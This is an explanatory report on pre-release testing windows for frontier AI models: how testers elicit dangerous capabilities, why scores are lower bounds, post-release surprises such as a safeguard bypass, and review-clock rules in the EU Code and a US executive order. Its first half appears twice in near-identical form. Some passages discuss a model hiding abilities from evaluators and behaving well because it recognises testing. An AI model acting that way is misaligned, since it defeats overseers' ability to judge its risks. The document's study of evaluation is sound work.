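# How long should pre-release testing of AI models last? Fixed review deadlines and capabilities found after release

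## Capability elicitation and review clocks explained

Developers of large AI models often let outside testers examine a new model before releasing it to the public. The testers look for abilities that people could misuse to cause serious harm, such as breaking into computer networks or helping someone make a biological weapon. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI or AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) are two government bodies that do this work. The time testers have with the model before release is called the review window, and people disagree about how long it should last.

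People disagree about how long pre-release testing should last because a developer can finish training a model without knowing everything it can do, and users and researchers keep discovering abilities afterwards. *The Elicitation Game*, a 2025 paper on methods for drawing out hidden abilities, notes that researchers have found such abilities in many models, "sometimes long after initial release". Whether a longer review would have found these abilities before release depends on how testers measure an ability and on exactly which abilities were found later.

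### How testers measure a dangerous ability

In a test of hacking skill, for example, the testers set up a target computer system and hide a short string of text, the flag, inside it. A language model on its own only produces text, so they wrap it in a scaffold (or harness), which is software that passes the model's commands to a real command line, returns the results, and lets the model try again after an error. They also set a budget, usually in tokens, the word fragments in which a model reads and writes. The attempt counts as a success if the model finds the flag before the budget runs out, and as a failure otherwise.

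AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* (October 2024) describes tests of this kind and some slower ones. In red teaming, experts probe the model by hand. In an uplift study, researchers compare how well people do a task with the model's help and with ordinary tools such as a search engine. AISI sorted its work into tiers. Automated tests take a few days to run, tests that need manual effort to get more out of the model take one to two weeks, and full red teaming, perhaps with an uplift study, takes several weeks. A worrying result in a quick tier triggers the slower one. AISI left open how far the quick tests can substitute for the slow ones and where they would miss something.

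Capability elicitation is the effort to get more out of the model. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* lists common techniques: prompting the model to break a task into parts, giving it tools, generating many answers and keeping the best, and having several copies of the model criticise one another. Testers may also fine-tune the model, or train it further on a small set of relevant tasks. They may also have to get past its safeguards, the measures that stop users from drawing on dangerous abilities, because a refusal reveals little about what the model can do.

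### Why the score is a lower bound

Success in such a test shows that the model can do the task, but failure is much weaker evidence that it can't. One of AISI's hacking tests would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. According to AISI's *More compute, more capability* (2026), no model completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens. A tester who stopped every run at 10 million tokens would have recorded only failures, even for models that could do the task.

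AISI therefore treats a score as a lower bound if success is still rising with the budget when the test stops. A curve that has flattened is better evidence of a limit, but it isn't conclusive. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) points out that extra computation may be useless for that task, or the test may have given the model no way to use it.

The same reasoning applies to the testers' other choices. In *Restricting the Model, Missing the System*, Riegler, Schwall and colleagues (2026) argue that a developer's own tests measure what its prompts, scaffold and fine-tuning budget elicited, and that an outsider with a better scaffold, more computation or different ideas can elicit more. They want developers to publish each result as a lower bound, together with the test conditions. *Frontier Lag* (2026) goes further, arguing that a claim about a model's abilities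 that omits those conditions is a claim about one testing configuration.

Sometimes the tasks are too easy to measure the limit of a model's ability. AISI found that two 2026 models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, solved nearly all of the longest tasks in its suite of narrow hacking problems, so it could not tell from those tasks how much harder the problems could get before the models failed.

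Scores can also be too high. If testers tune their prompts on the same tasks they later use for scoring, the scores overstate the model's ability, so AISI keeps the two sets of tasks separate. Luck can also affect the score when a test has few attempts. A score is therefore a lower bound on capability only if the test is run carefully, and even then it has some statistical error.

A harder problem arises if the model hides an ability. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) gives a mathematical argument that a sufficiently discerning model could behave exactly like one that lacks the ability. Evaluators then couldn't set an upper limit on what the model can do from its behaviour alone. The argument implies that pressing such a model harder doesn't help, though a more discerning evaluator might. A few more weeks of the same tests would therefore do very little to solve this problem.

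The elicitation gap is the difference between what a model did in a test and the most it can be made to do. Nobody can observe that maximum directly. Testers learn that there was a gap when someone gets a higher score from the same model, and the increase tells them only the gap's minimum size. The gap also depends on who is using the model, since a criminal with a laptop and a state agency with a data centre can get different things out of it. AISI uses elicitation experiments partly to represent attackers with different skills and resources.

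### Four kinds of surprise after release

Four different events could explain a newspaper report that a released model can do something its testers never mentioned. Longer testing would help much more with some of them than with others.

The testers may have under-used the model they had. AISI and the security company Irregular reran hacking tests with much larger token budgets than usual. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that about 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens, with no new technique needed. Longer testing is better suited to finding this kind of missed capability than any other, provided that testers use the time for longer runs. Time may not be the main constraint, though, because an average run at the 50-million-token limit cost only around $10, and the expense came from the number of tasks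 and repeats.

Somebody may also have improved the model's performance after release with a new scaffold (the software around the model) or a round of fine-tuning. Techniques like these, which improve a finished model without repeating its main training, are called post-training enhancements. Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, ran five models through three scaffolds on a benchmark of general office-assistant tasks. The choice of scaffold changed Claude Opus 4.7's accuracy by as much as 28 percentage points, though not all of that comes from the scaffold's structure, because the simplest scaffold had a somewhat different set of tools. All three scaffolds already existed, so the result illustrates how much a better scaffold could add, not a discovery made after release. A longer test catches this kind of enhancement if the testers have the time and skill to build it themselves,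 but if it depends on an idea nobody has had yet, they would have to wait until someone has it.

Another possibility is that the ability was already known and a safeguard failed. Anthropic had openly described Claude Fable 5's hacking skills and released the model on 9 June 2026 with safeguards around them. Amazon researchers then found prompts that got the model to identify software vulnerabilities despite the safeguards, and by 12 June the US government had responded with export controls. Anthropic calls the bypass minor in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) and says that weaker models could find the same flaws. The bypass exposed no error in the measurement of capability. More review time could catch a failure like this, but only if reviewers spend it attacking the safeguards, because capability tests with the safeguards switched off would miss it.

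Finally, the developer may have shipped something different under the same or a similar name. Fable 5 came back on 1 July with a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, and Anthropic warned that it would block harmless requests more often. That change tightened the safeguards, but an update can also add tools or raise ability. A review of the June version, however long, could not have covered changes made afterwards. Testers may also find it hard to know which version they are testing. Starace had to use dated names for some models because the plain name was only an alias, and could not pin Google's preview model to a fixed version. AISI suggested testing again after significant updates, and also when outsiders release new agent software or find new ways to elicit abilities.

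Of these events, only under-use and later enhancement reveal an elicitation gap as defined above. Counting broken safeguards and new versions as "capabilities found after release" will make the original tests look worse than they were.

### Eliciting an ability and creating one

When a model fails a test and then passes it after fine-tuning, it can be hard to tell whether the model already had the ability or gained it from the fine-tuning. The testers missed something if the model already had the ability, but perhaps not if the fine-tuning created it.

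Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, propose basing the distinction on what they call accessible support, the set of behaviours that a model can practically produce within a finite budget. Training counts as elicitation if it makes behaviours in this set more frequent, and as creation if it enlarges the set.

Their mathematics starts from a common form of reinforcement learning, in which a model earns a reward for good answers but pays a penalty for drifting from its original behaviour. The best solution to that problem is

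$$q^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\;p_0(y\mid x)\;\exp\!\left(\frac{R(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

Here $p_0(y\mid x)$ is the original probability of answer $y$ to prompt $x$, and $q^*$ is the probability after training. $R$ is the reward, $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty, and $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to one. Training multiplies the original probability by a factor that grows with the reward, so an answer that starts with zero probability stays at zero whatever its reward.

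Suppose, using invented numbers, that a model gives a dangerous but correct answer once in 10,000 tries and a useless answer the rest of the time, and that the correct answer earns 5 more points in training. With $\beta=1$, training multiplies the odds of the correct answer by about 148, so it appears roughly 1.5% of the time. With $\beta=0.5$, the factor is about 22,000, and the correct answer appears 69% of the time. A tester able to recognise the answer would have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once in 30,000 tries of the original model, even though the increase after training would look like a new ability on a chart.

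Li and Liu sort behaviours into four regions by how hard they are to reach. The model produces basin behaviours in ordinary use. Tail behaviours, like the answer above, turn up when the model is sampled many times. Barrier behaviours require a chain of unlikely intermediate steps, so sampling whole answers rarely produces them, and the model needs search, feedback on partial progress, or tools. Unsupported behaviours are the hardest to reach, because the model lacks what it needs to produce them until someone supplies new information or a different kind of training.

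Reviewers will find abilities that appear only rarely by making more attempts. Getting past barriers takes engineering, and no amount of testing will reveal an ability the model lacks.

The regions have no fixed borders. A language model gives nearly every string of text some tiny probability, so almost no output is strictly impossible, and the definition depends on what "practically" means. Li and Liu acknowledge that the regions depend on the base model, the sampling method, the scoring method and the computing budget, and they offer no single procedure for measuring them. For example, a rich laboratory can find an answer that appears once in a billion tries, but a small one can't.

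Terminology adds to the confusion. AISI counts tools and scaffolds as elicitation techniques, while on Li and Liu's account the same tools may create a capability by opening a path over a barrier. I don't think the choice of term matters much for a release decision.

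## Capability elicitation and review clocks explained

Developers of large AI models often let outside testers examine a new model before its public release. The testers look for abilities that could cause serious harm if misused, such as breaking into computer networks or helping someone make a biological weapon. Two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), do this work. The time testers have with the model before release is called the review window, and people disagree about how long it should last.

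People disagree about how long review should last because a developer can finish training a model without knowing everything it can do. *The Elicitation Game*, a 2025 paper on methods for drawing out hidden abilities, notes that users and researchers have discovered new abilities many times, "sometimes long after initial release". Whether a longer review would have found those abilities first depends on how testers measure an ability and on what exactly was found later.

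### How testers measure a dangerous ability

In a test of hacking skill, for example, testers hide a short string of text, called the flag, in a target computer system. A language model on its own only produces text, so the testers connect it to a scaffold (or harness), which is software that passes the model's commands to a real command line, returns the results, and lets the model try again after an error. They also set a budget, usually in tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes. The attempt counts as a success if the model finds the flag and as a failure if the budget runs out first.

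AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, from October 2024, sorts tests into tiers. Automated tests take a few days to run. Tests that need manual effort to get more out of the model take one to two weeks. Full red teaming, in which experts probe the model by hand, takes several weeks. It may include an uplift study, which compares how well people do a task with the model's help and with ordinary tools such as a search engine. A worrying result in a quick tier triggers a slower one. AISI listed as an open question how far the quick tests can replace the slow ones, and where they would miss something.

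Capability elicitation means trying to get better performance out of a model. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* lists common techniques: prompting the model to break a task into parts, giving it access to tools, generating many answers and keeping the best, and having several copies of the model criticise one another. Testers may also fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a small set of relevant tasks. They may have to get past its safeguards, the measures that stop users from accessing dangerous abilities, because a refusal reveals little about whether the model can do the task.

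### Why the score is a lower bound

Success in such a test proves that the model can do the task, but failure is much weaker evidence that it can't. One of AISI's hacking tests would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. According to AISI's *More compute, more capability* (2026), no model completed it on a budget of less than 30 million tokens. A tester who stopped every run at 10 million tokens would have recorded only failures, even for models that could complete the test with a larger budget.

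AISI therefore treats a score as a lower bound if success is still rising with the budget when the test stops. On one medical benchmark, every model's score levelled off within its usual budget, which is better evidence of a limit. However, *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) points out that a flat curve may mean either that extra computation is useless for the task or that the test gave the model no way to use it.

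The same reasoning applies to everything else the testers chose. Riegler, Schwall and colleagues (2026), in *Restricting the Model, Missing the System*, apply it to developers' own tests, arguing that a developer measures what its own prompts, scaffold and fine-tuning budget elicited, and that an outsider with a better scaffold, more computation or different hunches can elicit more. Riegler and colleagues want developers to publish each result as a lower bound, with the test conditions. *Frontier Lag* (2026) goes further, arguing that a claim about a model's abilities that omits those conditions is a claim about one testing configuration.

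Sometimes a test's tasks are too easy to measure a model's limits. AISI found that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, two 2026 models, solved nearly all of the longest tasks in its suite of narrow hacking problems, so it could not tell from those tasks how much harder a problem they could solve.

Scores can also be too high. Testers inflate a model's score if they tune their prompts on the same tasks they later use for scoring, so AISI keeps the two sets of tasks separate. Luck can also raise a score when a test has few attempts. A score is therefore a lower bound on the model's capability only if the test was careful, and even then it has some statistical error.

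A harder problem arises if the model doesn't cooperate. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) argues mathematically that a sufficiently discerning model could behave exactly like one that lacks the ability being tested. Evaluators then couldn't establish an upper limit on its abilities from behaviour alone. The argument implies that pressing such a model harder doesn't help, though a more discerning evaluator might. A few more weeks of the same tests would do very little to address this problem.

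The elicitation gap is the difference between what a model did in a test and what people can get the same model to do. Nobody observes the full extent of what people can get it to do, so testers learn there was a gap when someone beats the old score, and the improvement gives only the gap's minimum size. The gap also depends on who is using the model, since a state agency with a data centre can get different things out of it than a criminal with a laptop. AISI uses elicitation experiments partly to represent attackers with different skills and resources.

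### Four kinds of surprise after release

If a newspaper reports that a released model can do something its testers never mentioned, any of four different things could have happened. A longer test would help with some of them much more than with others.

The testers may have under-used the model. AISI and the security company Irregular ran hacking tests with much larger token budgets than usual, and AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that about 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 to 50 million tokens. These additional successes required no new technique. A longer testing period is most likely to help in this situation, provided that the testers spend the time on longer runs. Time may not be the main constraint, though. An average run at the 50-million limit cost around $10, and the testing was expensive because of the number of tasks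 and repeats.

Post-training enhancements may also explain a capability found after release. These techniques, such as a new scaffold (the software around the model) or a round of fine-tuning, can raise what a finished model achieves without repeating its main training. Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, ran five models through three scaffolds on a benchmark of general-assistant tasks. The choice of scaffold changed Claude Opus 4.7's accuracy by as much as 28 percentage points, though some of that difference may be due to the simplest scaffold's somewhat different set of tools. All three scaffolds were available at the time, so the result only illustrates how much a better one, arriving later, could add. Testers can catch such an enhancement if they have the time and skill to build it themselves, but if it depends on an idea nobody has had yet, they would have to wait until somebody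 has it.

Another possibility is that the developer knew about the ability and a safeguard failed. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with strong safeguards around its hacking skills, and gave the same underlying model, with fewer safeguards, to a few trusted partners. Amazon researchers found prompts that got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities, and on 12 June the US government responded with export controls. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls the bypass minor and reports that weaker models could find the same flaws. Whatever its severity, the bypass did not show that the model's capabilities had been measured wrongly. More review time could catch a failure like this only if reviewers spent it attacking the safeguards, because capability tests run with the safeguards switched off would miss it.

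Finally, the developer may have shipped something different under the same or a similar name. Fable 5 came back on 1 July with a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, and Anthropic warned that it would flag harmless ones more often. Tests of the June version did not cover this change. It tightened the safeguards, but an update can also add tools or raise ability, and no review of the old version, however long, can catch what a developer changes afterwards. It can also be hard for testers to know which version they are testing. Starace had to use dated names for some models because the plain name was only an alias, and could not pin Google's preview model to a fixed version. AISI suggested testing again after significant updates, and when outsiders release new agent software or find new ways to elicit abilities.

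Counting broken safeguards and new model versions as "capabilities found after release" will make the original capability tests look worse than they were, because neither is an elicitation gap.

### Eliciting an ability and creating one

When a model fails a test but passes after fine-tuning, it may have had the ability all along or gained it from the extra training. If it already had the ability, the testers missed something, but if the training added it, there may have been nothing to miss.

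Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, propose a distinction based on a model's "accessible support", the set of behaviours it can practically produce within a finite budget. They call training elicitation if it makes behaviours in this set more frequent, and creation if it enlarges the set.

Their mathematics covers a common form of reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers and penalises drift from the model's original behaviour. The best solution to that problem is

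$$q^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\;p_0(y\mid x)\;\exp\!\left(\frac{R(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

Here $p_0(y\mid x)$ is the original probability of answer $y$ to prompt $x$, and $q^*$ is the probability after training. $R$ is the reward, $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty, and $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to one. Training multiplies the old probability by a factor that grows with the reward, so an answer whose old probability is zero stays at zero whatever its reward.

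As a hypothetical example, suppose a model gives a dangerous but correct answer once in 10,000 tries and a useless answer the rest of the time, and the correct answer earns 5 points more. With $\beta=1$, training multiplies the odds of the correct answer by about 148, so it appears roughly 1.5% of the time. With $\beta=0.5$, the factor is about 22,000, and the correct answer appears 69% of the time. A tester able to recognise the answer would have had a 95% chance of seeing it at least once in 30,000 tries with the original model, even though the increase would look like a new ability on a chart.

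Li and Liu sort behaviours by how hard they are to reach. Behaviours in basins appear in ordinary use. Behaviours in tails, like the answer above, appear when the model is sampled many times. Behaviours behind barriers require a chain of unlikely intermediate steps, so sampling whole answers rarely works and the model needs search, feedback on partial progress, or tools. Unsupported behaviours are the hardest to reach, because the model has nothing to build on until someone supplies new information or a different kind of training.

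The reason a capability hasn't appeared in testing largely determines what work the reviewer has to do. If the model shows the capability only rarely, more attempts will find it. If something is blocking it, the reviewer needs to engineer a way around the barrier. If the model lacks the capability, no amount of testing will produce it.

The regions have no fixed borders. A language model gives nearly every string of text some tiny probability, so almost no answer is strictly impossible, and the definition depends on the word "practically". Li and Liu accept that the regions depend on the base model, the sampling method, how success is scored and the computing budget, and they offer no single procedure for measuring them. For example, an answer that appears once in a billion tries is out of reach for a small laboratory but perhaps not for a rich one.

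Inconsistent terminology adds to the confusion. AISI counts tools and scaffolds among its elicitation techniques, while for Li and Liu the same tools may create a capability by opening a path over a barrier. For a release decision, the label matters less than what people could do with the released model on budgets they can afford.

### The four settings of a review clock

A review clock is a rule that sets how long a review may or must last and what happens when the time is up. The effect of a given number of days depends on whether it is a minimum, which guarantees reviewers that much time; a maximum, which guarantees the developer that the review will end by then; or a target, which is not binding.

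The rule also needs an event that starts the clock, such as the developer's notice or the day reviewers get a working copy. It may let certain events, such as an alarming result, stop or extend the clock. And it needs a default for when reviewers have not decided by the deadline, which could allow the developer to release the model, forbid release, or require the developer to wait for an extension.

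US drug regulation sets a review clock for trials of new drugs. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *General requirements for use of an investigational new drug* (2011), a company may begin testing a new drug on people 30 days after the Food and Drug Administration receives its application, even if the agency has not responded. The agency can block the trial with a "clinical hold" or let it start sooner.

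The American rule for AI models also mentions 30 days, but as a maximum. President Trump's order of June 2026, *Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026), directed agencies to design a voluntary framework under which developers could give the government access to certain models for "up to 30 days" before release to other trusted partners. Three days would fit that wording. The order also rules out reading it as authority for mandatory preclearance, so its text lets a developer go ahead when the period ends. Officials finalised the framework in August but did not publish it, CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. It was still unpublished in mid-October, when Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, called the arrangement a de facto licensing system. Outsiders therefore could not easily judge the framework's other terms or how far practice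 followed the order's text.

A hypothetical model, Larch, shows how much the settings matter. Its developer notifies the reviewers on 1 March, gives them working access on 8 March, and on 21 March replaces the model with a further-trained version that it plans to sell. Two countries each promise a "30-day review".

| Setting | Clock A | Clock B |
|---|---|---|
| Length | At most 30 days | At least 30 days |
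| Start | Developer's notice | Working access to the version for release |
| Stop or extend | Nothing | A new version restarts the clock; reviewers may add 14 days if scores are still rising |
| Default on expiry | Release | No release until the reviewers decide |

Clock A runs out on 31 March. The reviewers have had ten days with the version that customers will get, enough for automated tests and a little manual work. Larch's hacking score still rises with every increase in the token budget, but the reviewers have no power to act on that, and the model goes on sale.

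Clock B restarts on 21 March and reaches its thirtieth day on 20 April. The reviewers see the same rising curve, take their extra 14 days, and finish on 4 May. They have had 44 days with the right version, which gave them time to build a better scaffold and attack the safeguards. Customers have waited at least 34 days longer for Larch. The wait also has no fixed limit, because clock B keeps the model off the market until the reviewers reach a decision, even if a staff shortage delays them.

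## How many days reviewers get today

Most of the outside reviews whose length is public lasted between three working days and three weeks. Developers disclose these lengths inconsistently in system cards, the reports they publish alongside new models, and evaluators sometimes give them in their own write-ups. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by the blogger miclchen, lists the figures for models from GPT-4 in March 2023 to GPT-5.5 in April 2026. miclchen used Claude Opus 4.6 for the research, spot-checked and corrected the results, and advises readers who need verified figures to consult the original documents.

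A survey of published evaluation reports in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) similarly found that outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had one week of access. For two of the groups that tested Sonnet 4.5, the survey gives a figure of less than a week.

### Documented review windows

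The table shows the review windows on miclchen's list that belong to a single named reviewer. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) tests how well models can act on their own, Apollo Research looks for deceptive behaviour, and SecureBio tests for biological risks. Developers rarely disclose how many working days reviewers had, so figures marked "up to" count every weekday in the window, including public holidays.

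| Model and release | Reviewer | Access | Working days of testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini, September 2024 | METR | 12 days | Up to 9 |
| o1-preview, September 2024 | METR | 6 days | Up to 5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | METR | About a week | Up to 5 for most of the work |
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 days | Up to 5 |
| o3 and o4-mini, April 2025 | METR | 15 days or three weeks | Up to 15 |
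| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | Up to 28 days | About 15 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | UK AISI | 7 days or less | Up to 5 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR | Two weeks | Up to 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | UK AISI | 8 days | Up to 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | CAISI | One week | Up to 5, with at least 2 to 3 days of red teaming |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | UK AISI | Not stated | 3 |
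| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | CAISI | One week | Up to 5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | Apollo Research | First checkpoint 12 days before release | Not stated |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days | Up to 6 |

OpenAI's o3 system card gives the length of METR's work as 15 days, while METR's report gives it as three weeks. The figures agree if OpenAI counted only working days, but if it counted calendar days, METR had only about eleven weekdays.

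METR's review of GPT-5 is the longest recent one on the list. METR received a first checkpoint, a version of the model saved during development, on 10 July 2025. It shared preliminary results on 1 August, and OpenAI released the model on 7 August. There were 20 weekdays from the first checkpoint through the day before release, but METR may have lost access sooner. Its evaluation took three weeks.

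UK AISI had the shortest review, with three days to test Claude Opus 4.6. By AISI's 2024 estimates, three working days would be enough for the automated tests and little else, unless AISI had become much faster by then.

Reviewers of earlier models seem to have had longer. Outside testers started work on GPT-4o in early March 2024, about two and a half months before its launch on 13 May, and continued into late June. Google gave outside groups "a number of weeks" with Gemini 1.5 Pro in early 2024. OpenAI started recruiting outside experts for GPT-4 about seven months before launch, but did not state how long each expert had the model.

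These figures aren't enough to show that review time has fallen steeply, because they measure different things. The GPT-4o figure covers a whole testing programme, in which people tried several unfinished versions, and nobody has published how long any one participant spent on it. The later figures mostly cover one organisation's work. Many developers also had outsiders test a model without publishing how long the testing took, so the disclosed windows may not be typical.

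The list ends before the models of summer and autumn 2026. SecureBio has since assessed at least one more model before release, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. SecureBio's Principles and Practices for Model Assessment names the model but does not give the number of days.

### What a day of access includes

Reviewers sometimes test an earlier version of a model than the one customers get. METR spent its seven days with an earlier checkpoint of GPT-4.5, and UK AISI tested an early snapshot of Claude Sonnet 4.5. SecureBio had to test two checkpoints of GPT-5.5 in its eight days. In cases like these, the reviewers may never have tested the exact version that was released, and readers usually can't tell from the published testing periods how much the model changed afterwards.

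Reviewers also lose some days at the end. METR finished its tests of o1-preview on 9 September 2024, three days before the launch. For GPT-5, six days passed between METR's preliminary results and the release. Developers need that time to read the findings and act on them, so testing until the last evening gives reviewers more time but reduces their influence.

The number of people matters as well, since reviews of the same length can involve very different amounts of work. Microsoft's AI Red Team had more than 70 experts test GPT-5 over several weeks, though Microsoft is OpenAI's largest investor and so not an independent reviewer. By contrast, one METR employee spent three weeks in March 2026 attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes that exercise and a second one,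 in which METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating an incident. Neither exercise was a pre-release review, so the table doesn't include them.

Reviewers' level of access to the model can limit them more than the number of days they get. The survey of outside access describes three levels: black-box access, which only lets testers send prompts and read the answers; grey-box access, which adds some of the model's internal data and the ability to fine-tune it; and white-box access, which opens up all of its internals. An extra two weeks would not let a tester with black-box access fine-tune the model. The survey's comparison of short and long windows assumes constant staffing, so more days mean more expert hours, but the disclosed windows give no reason to think that staffing was constant in practice.

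### Why Apollo Research gave no assessment of Claude Opus 4.6

Apollo Research received a first checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.6 on Saturday 24 January 2026 and a second on Monday 26 January. Anthropic launched the model on Thursday 5 February. The system card does not give how long Apollo had access. According to miclchen, Apollo has indicated that it had less time for testing than those dates suggest.

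Apollo then declined to give a formal assessment because, according to the system card, it expected that "developing these experiments would have taken a significant amount of time". Apollo needed time to design new experiments, so more computing power or a few extra staff to run existing tests would not have solved the problem.

A few months earlier, Apollo had run into a related difficulty when Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed low rates of deception in its tests. Apollo raised the concern that the model might have behaved well because it recognised that it was being tested. An evaluator with that worry has to build a test the model won't recognise, because repeating the same test can't settle the question. Nobody can say in advance how many days it will take to build one.

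Anthropic released Opus 4.6 without a verdict from Apollo. No rule required Anthropic to wait, so release was the default when the review period ended. Apollo's refusal to give a verdict was still useful to readers of the system card. If the card had listed Apollo among the outside testers without comment, they could easily have assumed it had found no problems.

### The 20 business days in the EU Code of Practice

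The European Union has come closest to writing a number of days into its rules. Its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, includes a *Safety and Security Chapter* with commitments for companies that sign it and provide models with "systemic risk" (the EU's legal term for models that could cause the most widespread harm).

Appendix 3.4, on the resources that evaluation teams need, requires signatories to give the teams time to design or adapt their tests, debug them, run them and analyse the results, as appropriate for the risk, the method and the method's novelty. As an example, it gives "a period of at least 20 business days", which it calls "appropriate for most systemic risks and model evaluation methods".

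The text requires signatories only to provide enough time, and gives 20 business days as an illustration of what is usually enough. Charnock and colleagues at one point describe this more strongly, as a requirement to provide at least 20 business days for most evaluations. But a signatory that gave its reviewers eight days would not automatically be in breach. It could argue that eight days were adequate for a familiar automated test, though that would be harder to argue for a method that someone still had to invent.

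The same standard covers the company's own testers and outside ones. With two exceptions, Appendix 3.5 requires signatories to bring in qualified independent evaluators and give them adequate time under Appendix 3.4.

The first exception covers a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than an existing reference model. The company must foresee no materially different way for the new model to cause the harm in question. The new model must also score no higher than the reference model on quick benchmarks of general and risky abilities, apart from negligible differences or small gains that don't materially raise the risk. The company must also know of no other difference that would materially raise the risk. This exception is mostly useful for minor models, since a new flagship normally beats its predecessor on such benchmarks.

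The second exception applies if the company looked for qualified evaluators early and failed to appoint any. The Code's example of an early search is a public call that stays open for 20 business days. A company that uses this exception must treat the missing outside evidence as extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

The company makes that decision. The Code does not require the EU's AI Office to approve a model before its release. A signatory has to settle its general safety framework at least two weeks before putting the model on the market and complete a full risk assessment before release. The report on that assessment is due at the AI Office by the release date. It can arrive up to 15 business days later if the AI Office considers the company to be acting in good faith and the company promptly sends an interim report explaining why it judged the risks acceptable.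 The AI Office could therefore receive the complete test results three weeks after the model's release.

The Code is stricter about new versions. If a company deliberately changes a released model in a way that materially alters its abilities, for example through further training or new tools, it must finish a new full assessment before releasing the changed version. The assessment can reuse earlier work that is still appropriate, and the Code sets no separate number of days for it.

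### The evaluators' own standard

The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of independent testing organisations, gives the same number in AEF-1, its 2025 standard on minimum conditions for independent evaluations. miclchen quotes the standard as stating that "at least 20 business days are often necessary" when evaluators assess "substantially novel systems". The standard is more cautious than the Code in one respect, because it limits the figure to novel systems and says "often".

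*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) summarises AEF-1's conditions besides time as sufficient technical access, enough computing power to explore and repeat tests, and freedom for evaluators to choose their methods and present their own results. The paper points out that the standard presupposes an evaluator who already has access. A testing organisation can measure an engagement against AEF-1, but it can't use the standard to make a developer grant access sooner.

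Adan and colleagues also cite research on how depending on a company's resources gives researchers a reason to avoid findings that might jeopardize their future access. The same dependence could plausibly make evaluators reluctant to complain about a short testing window, since the developer decides who will test the next model.

AEF-1 can make a short review window visible, but the developer can still release the model on the day it had planned. SecureBio, which helped write the standard, discloses how long it had access for each assessment and how a shortage of time or access probably affected its judgement of the risk. Readers can then see that a reassuring result came from, say, six weekdays of work. SecureBio also reserves the right to publish its own report alongside the developer's.

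### Up to 30 days under Executive Order 14409

A May 2026 draft of the American executive order would have given the government up to 90 days of access, and some industry officials pushed to cut that to 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by a lobbying firm. Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026) also reports 90 days in earlier drafts. The order President Trump signed on 2 June reduced the figure to 30 days.

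These are calendar days, so 14 days contain 10 weekdays, 30 contain 20 to 22, and 90 contain 64 or 65. The American maximum is therefore about as long as the European example of an adequate minimum. Even the 14 days that some in the industry wanted would have been longer than most of the windows in the table.

Summaries of the order tend to omit the words "up to". The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, describes "a window of 30 days", but 30 days is the maximum in the official text, the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026).

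The order counts the days back from a release to trusted partners, such as operators of critical infrastructure, not from the public launch. If a developer plans to give a model to a group of banks on 1 September, the government's access could begin on 2 August at the earliest. The public might get the model the day after the banks do, or weeks later, because the order sets no length for the trusted-partner stage. It also doesn't provide for stopping or extending the count if a test finds something alarming.

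The order sets no deadline for the government to decide whether a model is covered. The 30 days apply to a "covered frontier model", and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models qualify, using a classified benchmark of hacking ability. A developer can ask for that decision while the model is still in development. The order does not settle whether government access for the benchmark counts towards the 30 days. A model with worrying biological abilities but ordinary hacking skills would presumably not qualify, because the threshold depends only on cyber capabilities.

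The order gives the government no veto. It rules out mandatory preclearance and requires no finding at the end of the access period, so the developer has no official decision to wait for. The government does have other powers, and it used export controls against Claude Fable 5 ten days after the signing. Those powers might lead a developer to cooperate beyond the order's access period to avoid a later confrontation, but the order itself doesn't require this.

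Under the four settings of a review clock, the Code and the order compare as follows.

| Setting | EU Code of Practice | Executive Order 14409 |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Adequate time, with at least 20 business days as an example | At most 30 calendar days |
| Start | No starting event | Counted back from the planned release to trusted partners |
| Stop or extend | A deliberate, material change to a released model requires a new assessment first | No provision |
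| Default on expiry | The company decides whether the risk is acceptable | The company may release |

Neither guarantees outside reviewers a fixed number of days with the final version, and under both the developer decides whether to release.

### The unpublished framework

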